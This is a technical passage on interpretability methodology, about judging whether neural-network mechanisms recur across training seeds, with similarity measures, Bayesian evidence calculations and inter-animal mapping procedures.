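| Measure | Tracks outputs, BERT | Tracks outputs, image network | Separates shortcuts, BERT | Separates shortcuts, image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| A weighted version of CCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
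| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard version) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Neighbour overlap does well here, but it scored only 0.35 at separating BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, while another measure scored 0.99. No measure was best on every test. CKA, for example, ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested in *Measuring the Measures* whether similarity measures could tell families of image networks apart, using 35 models that differed in architecture and in whether they had learned from labelled images. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average within families, and divided by the typical spread. The result was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching of neurons, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear prediction. *Comparing and Integrating Different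 Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* found the same general pattern.

A high value is good only if the families work differently. Linear prediction may separate them poorly because they contain much of the same information. Someone looking for a mechanism shared across architectures also wouldn't want a measure that mainly detects the architecture. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, because they can't fully control what their models learn. Sun and Toneva's hand-coded networks avoid this problem, but only for a small artificial task.

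### Are large models becoming more alike?

Floors and ceilings matter a great deal when testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks' representations converge as the networks improve, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of image and language models and 1,024 captioned images. They rescaled each score so that 0 meant no better than the 95th percentile of scores obtained after shuffling, and 1 meant a perfect match.

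Before this correction, CKA between language and image models rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction lowered that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. A correlation of 0.45 could still reflect a weaker trend.

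Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so a photograph of a car might have any other vehicle as a neighbour. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the neighbourhood always included 1% of the collection, the overlap between images and text also stayed stable.

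They also compared these scores with a ceiling, the similarity between two image models. On a set of photographs with long captions, image and language models reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA. The models share the few broad directions that dominate CKA but arrange finer details differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that convergence weakens, both among neighbours and overall, as the required agreement becomes stricter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that, beyond nearest neighbours, models share more links between inputs than chance predicts, but it does not establish that the number grows with model size. Above-chance similarity is therefore not enough to show that models are converging.

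### Statistically significant, but large enough to matter?

With 15 million items, the chance overlap between two lists of ten neighbours is about 0.0000007, so an overlap of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues give a figure of about 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) This would be significant on any reasonable test, even though more than 99% of the neighbours differ between the two models.

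A p-value measures how unlikely a score at least this high would be if the networks were unrelated. With 200 shuffles, a real score that exceeds every shuffled score gets a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, whether the gap is small or large. With enough inputs, even a trivial similarity becomes statistically significant. A correlation of 0.02 across 100,000 independent inputs is more than six standard deviations from zero, yet it explains only 0.04% of the variance.

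A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two groups of networks are equally similar. Five networks trained from different seeds give ten pairs, but each network appears in four of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than ten independent pairs would. A test on so little data could easily miss a large difference.

No single threshold, such as 0.8, can work for every measure and every pair of networks. It is better to choose one by scoring pairs known to work alike and pairs known to work differently, using the same measure, inputs and search procedure. For McCoy's BERTs, we could see whether pairs in which both networks use syntax score higher than pairs in which only one does. A threshold between the two sets of scores is reasonable for models like those tested if the sets barely overlap, but if they overlap heavily, no threshold will make that measure a reliable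 test.

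## Which standard does a claim of recurrence need?

Researchers often look for a mechanism in several networks to check whether they explained the first one correctly. Suppose a researcher has two explanations, E and F, of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. According to E, the network adds a and b first, as P does. According to F, it adds b and c first, as Q does. The researcher trains more networks from new seeds and tests each for E's mechanism. A match supports E over F only if a match is more likely when E is right about the first network than when F is.

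If a match has probability 0.8 when E is right and 0.2 when F is right, one match favours E by 4 to 1. Three independent matches have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 under E and 0.2³ = 0.008 under F, so they favour E by 64 to 1. After three matches, someone who thought E and F equally likely should be about 98% confident in E, and someone who started at 10 to 1 against E should favour it by 6.4 to 1.

These probabilities depend on how often networks trained alike also work alike, and on how accurate the test is. Suppose every network has either E's mechanism or F's, and define four quantities:

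- r_E is the chance that a new network has E's mechanism if the first network has it too.
- r_F is the chance that a new network has E's mechanism if the first network has F's.
- t is the chance that the test reports a match in a network with E's mechanism.
- f is the chance that it reports a match in a network with F's mechanism.

Then

P(match | E) − P(match | F) = (r_E − r_F)(t − f).

For example, r_E = 7/8, r_F = 1/8, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 give the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the test can't distinguish E's mechanism from F's, t equals f and the two probabilities are equal, so even a hundred matches favour neither explanation. The probabilities are also equal if r_E equals r_F, because the other networks then provide no evidence about the first.

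### Shared training and overeager methods

The figure of 64 to 1 assumes that the three matches are independent once we know which explanation is right. This assumption may fail for networks with the same training data and architecture, because a quirk of either could produce the same result in all of them. The method of analysis can also produce a match regardless of what the network does. The table shows how much three matches favour E as each of these problems becomes more likely.

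| Chance of the problem | One shared quirk decides all three results | The method matches any network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 50% | 6.3 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 4.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

At worst, a shared quirk reduces three matches to the value of one. A method that always finds a match makes all three worthless.

In Trott's study of Pythia models, the curves showing how attention to the preceding token developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But all of these models learned from the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that the heads would develop at the same time on other text. Training on different data makes a shared quirk less likely, but it also makes the new network a poorer guide to the first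 one, which brings r_E and r_F closer together.

The unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues fit even untrained networks, so a match can come from the method rather than from the networks. Researchers therefore have to measure how often their own method produces such matches.

### Too coarse and too fine

The next table compares three standards for deciding between E and F.

| What counts as a match | Probability if E is right | Probability if F is right |
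|---|---|---|
| The new network gives the same outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping a + b between inputs has the predicted effect | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The new network has the same weights | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Equal outputs are too loose a standard, because every network that adds correctly meets it. Requiring identical weights is too strict, because even if two seeds led to the same ten hidden neurons, the chance that those neurons would be in the same order is about 1 in 3.6 million. Under either standard, a researcher will get the same result whether or not the networks share a mechanism.

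The standard therefore has to be finer than the difference between the two explanations. This can be hard to judge, but a simulation can test it directly. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used a known model to simulate behavioural data, then fitted competing models to the data through a learned linear transformation. Even with millions of simulated trials, the true model was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, because the transformation was flexible enough to make wrong models fit. Perfect IIA was even less decisive in the small logic networks of Méloux and colleagues, where fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

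The standard also has to be coarse enough to ignore differences that don't matter to either explanation. Suppose we add an irrelevant requirement that half of all networks meet by chance. This halves both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.1, so a match still favours E by 4 to 1. But if E is right, the chance that three networks all match falls from 51% to 6.4%.

Requiring a mechanism to sit in the same layer can be too strict. In the smallest Pythia model that Trott studied, the heads that attend to the preceding token tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Requiring identical circuits can also be too strict. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers into programs written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. With ten seeds per task, the recovered programs tended to be similar.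 Two models sometimes yielded the same program even though their circuits, with unneeded parts removed, were different.

Which differences matter depends on the explanations being compared. Swapping a + b can separate E from F, but it can't separate two explanations with the same order of addition that differ in whether the network stores the sum in one neuron or many. The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition fits both the clock and the pizza, so finding it in every network favours neither. If no definition of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose, as Blass and colleagues argue, a researcher has to start from the competing explanations and choose a standard that separates them. The choice would matter less for tasks so hard that networks solving them must match neuron by neuron, as in the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi.

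### Fixing the standard before looking

A researcher who tries several standards and reports the one that worked will find matches more often, even if F is right. Suppose there are five independent standards, each with a 0.8 chance of a match under E and 0.2 under F. If the researcher can choose a different standard for each network, the chance of at least one match per network is 0.9997 under E and 0.67 under F, so matches in all three networks favour E by only 3.3 to 1. If the researcher must use one standard for all three networks but can choose it after seeing the results, the ratio is about 25 to 1.

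The rule for choosing which networks to compare should also be fixed in advance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports on eight language models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Three of them trained badly, and broken models can be deceptively easy to interpret. The researchers listed all eight but excluded those three on quality alone, using a rule they had fixed before computing any interpretability scores. The excluded models had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, so any cut-off between 19.7 and 21.6 would have excluded the same three.

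### Letting a population choose the standard

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a neural network with a brain. No two mice have the same neurons, but researchers want to say that two mice process images in the same way. In *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) suggest learning from the animals which differences to ignore. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest class of mappings that still accurately predicts one animal's neural responses from another's in the same brain area.

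Researchers can apply the same idea to a population of neural networks:

1. They show the same inputs to every network and record the activations.
2. They list several classes of mappings, from strict ones, such as pairing up individual neurons, to flexible ones, such as linear or nonlinear maps.
3. For each class, they fit mappings between the same layer of different networks, in both directions, and measure how well these predict activations on new inputs.
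4. They check that the class still gives low scores to pairs of different layers.
5. They keep the strictest class that predicts about as well as the looser ones.
6. They use only this class to compare new networks with the population.

Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling inter-animal variability*, tried this on neural network models of mouse vision that differed only in their seeds. They fitted mappings for six pairs of networks, using 8,000 images. Before ReLU, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) gave the best predictions. After ReLU, a two-step mapping that first predicted which neurons would be active, then how strongly, was slightly better. Scores began to level off at about 100 neurons and 200 images before ReLU, and at about 500 of each after it.

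Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024), in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, then tested whether a class of mappings can recognise the same layer in different networks as well as separate different layers. They used networks with noisy neurons and a smooth version of ReLU called softplus. Their measure, the silhouette score, is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a layer's average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks, and b is its average dissimilarity to the most similar other layer. These made-up values show how mappings can be too strict or too flexible:

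| Mappings | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| About right | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Too flexible | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Strict mappings make everything look different, including layers that correspond. Flexible mappings make everything look alike.

In the experiment, matching individual neurons gave worse predictions than ridge regression and also a lower silhouette score. The best class on both measures was

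y ≈ g(W·g⁻¹(x)),

where g is softplus, x and y are the two networks' activations, and W is a fitted linear map. This mapping undoes the first network's softplus, applies the linear map, and then applies softplus again. Researchers had commonly assumed that stricter mappings identify mechanisms better but predict less accurately. For these networks, there was no such trade-off.

Thobani and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods in recordings from 31 mice. But the mice saw only 118 stimuli, and each mouse contributed about 50 neurons per brain area. Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues had estimated that a reliable comparison needs at least 500 stimuli and 300 neurons. Thobani and colleagues partly compensated by pooling the neurons of all the other mice to predict each mouse's responses, but this can't make up for the small number of stimuli.

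The mouse data also showed why the mappings should run in both directions. Neuron matching separated the candidate networks better than ridge regression when the researchers predicted mouse responses from the networks, but ridge regression did better when they predicted the networks' responses from the mice. A network may contain patterns that the brain lacks, and a flexible mapping from the network to the brain can fit the brain's responses without using them.

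*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a related pass mark. A network must match the brain in its behaviour, and its internal activations must differ from a brain's no more than those of individual brains naturally differ from one another.

### What if the population doesn't share a mechanism?

The procedure assumes that the individuals work alike. Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues expect neural responses to be highly similar within a species because they expect findings to generalise across animals. That may be reasonable for mice, but it assumes the answer when the question is whether networks trained from different seeds share a mechanism. A match between seeds is not evidence of recurrence if researchers chose the mappings to produce it.

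If a population mixes two mechanisms, the procedure can also select a standard too loose to tell them apart. Suppose half of the networks run P, and their middle layer holds s = a + b, c, and an unused copy of a. The other half run Q, and their middle layer holds a, t = b + c, and an unused copy of c. Pairing up neurons works within each half but not between them, because s and t have no counterparts in the other half. Linear maps work between any two of the networks, since t = s + c − a and s = a + t − c. The procedure therefore selects linear maps, and all the networks count as matching. If all the networks had run P, pairing up neurons would have been enough, and this stricter standard would have distinguished them from Q.

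One solution is to choose the class of mappings using networks whose mechanism we already know, such as Sun and Toneva's hand-coded transformers, and then apply that class to other networks. Another is to look at each pair's score instead of the average, because the scores for neuron matching would form two clear groups in the mixed population. McCoy's 100 BERTs, only some of which used syntax, show that a mixed population is a realistic concern.

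Even the right class of mappings compares only activations, so it can't show how later layers use them.

### Standards for different claims

The table lists four claims that researchers might make about a set of networks. For each claim, it gives the weakest adequate standard and a competing explanation that the standard has to rule out.

| Claim | Competing explanation | Weakest adequate standard |
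|---|---|---|
| A feature exists in each network | It comes from the inputs or the method of analysis | A simple map, such as a linear one, recovers the feature on new inputs, and does so much better than in untrained networks |
| Each network uses a certain variable | The information is present but idle | Swapping the variable between inputs changes the output as predicted, and deleting it does damage |
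| Each network runs a certain algorithm | Another algorithm gives the same outputs | Swaps and deletions give the predicted results for every intermediate variable, on inputs where the competing algorithms predict different outputs |
| The networks' behaviour will generalise alike | They rely on different properties that coincide in the training data | The networks give the same outputs on inputs where those properties conflict |

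Trott's results support a claim of the first type. He identified the heads by their attention patterns, and he notes that he did not investigate how they affect the models' predictions. The heads recur across seeds, but to show that each model uses them in the same way, researchers would need to intervene on them.

The last claim can be tested without looking inside the networks, but only with the right inputs. If the networks might recognise cows by shape or by grass, photographs of cows on sand would be a good test, though they would not show whether the networks also respond alike to drawings of cows. If researchers can't produce the relevant inputs in advance, a shared algorithm is some evidence that the networks will generalise alike. It is weaker evidence than a direct test, because unfamiliar inputs may activate other parts of the networks.

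### If the mechanism doesn't recur

An explanation of one network can be correct even if no other network has the same mechanism. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied transformers with three layers and one attention head per layer, made just wide enough to fit three competing induction circuits. After training, the researchers rebuilt each network with only one of the three circuits at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest error as the winner. Across several thousand seeds, the winner depended on the starting weights. Someone who correctly identified the circuit in one network could therefore fail to find it in another.

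A simple model shows how much such failures should count. Suppose each network has either E's mechanism or F's, and the test is never wrong. We don't know what share q of networks trained this way have E's mechanism, and at first we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If k further networks have E's mechanism and m have F's, the evidence about the first network favours E by

∫ q^(k+1)(1 − q)^m dq / ∫ q^k(1 − q)^(m+1) dq = (k + 1)/(m + 1),

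where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Three matches and no failures favour E by 4 to 1. This is much less than 64 to 1 because all three results depend on the same unknown share. Three failures and no matches count against E by 4 to 1. If interventions on the first network had already favoured E by 100 to 1, E would still be ahead by 25 to 1.

If we already know how often training produces each mechanism, studying the other networks gives us no more evidence about the first. For example, if each mechanism appears in half of all networks, r_E and r_F are both one half, so neither a match nor a failure favours either explanation of the first network.

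A failure is also weaker evidence if the test often misses the mechanism. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their training seeds. With dictionaries of 512 features, 91.8% had a match, but with 32,768 features only 54.5% did. Suppose the test in the first example detected E's mechanism 54.5% of the time instead of 90%, with the other numbers unchanged. A match would still favour E by about 3 to 1, but a failure would count against it by only 1.7 to 1, down from 4 to 1.

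Failures matter more for general claims. Trott distinguishes between describing one model and using it to learn about a wider population of models. If three of four networks add b and c first, then networks trained this way don't always add a and b first, even if E explains the fourth perfectly. Matches don't establish a general claim beyond the population the researchers sampled, and Trott notes that the models available for study are not a representative sample of all possible models.
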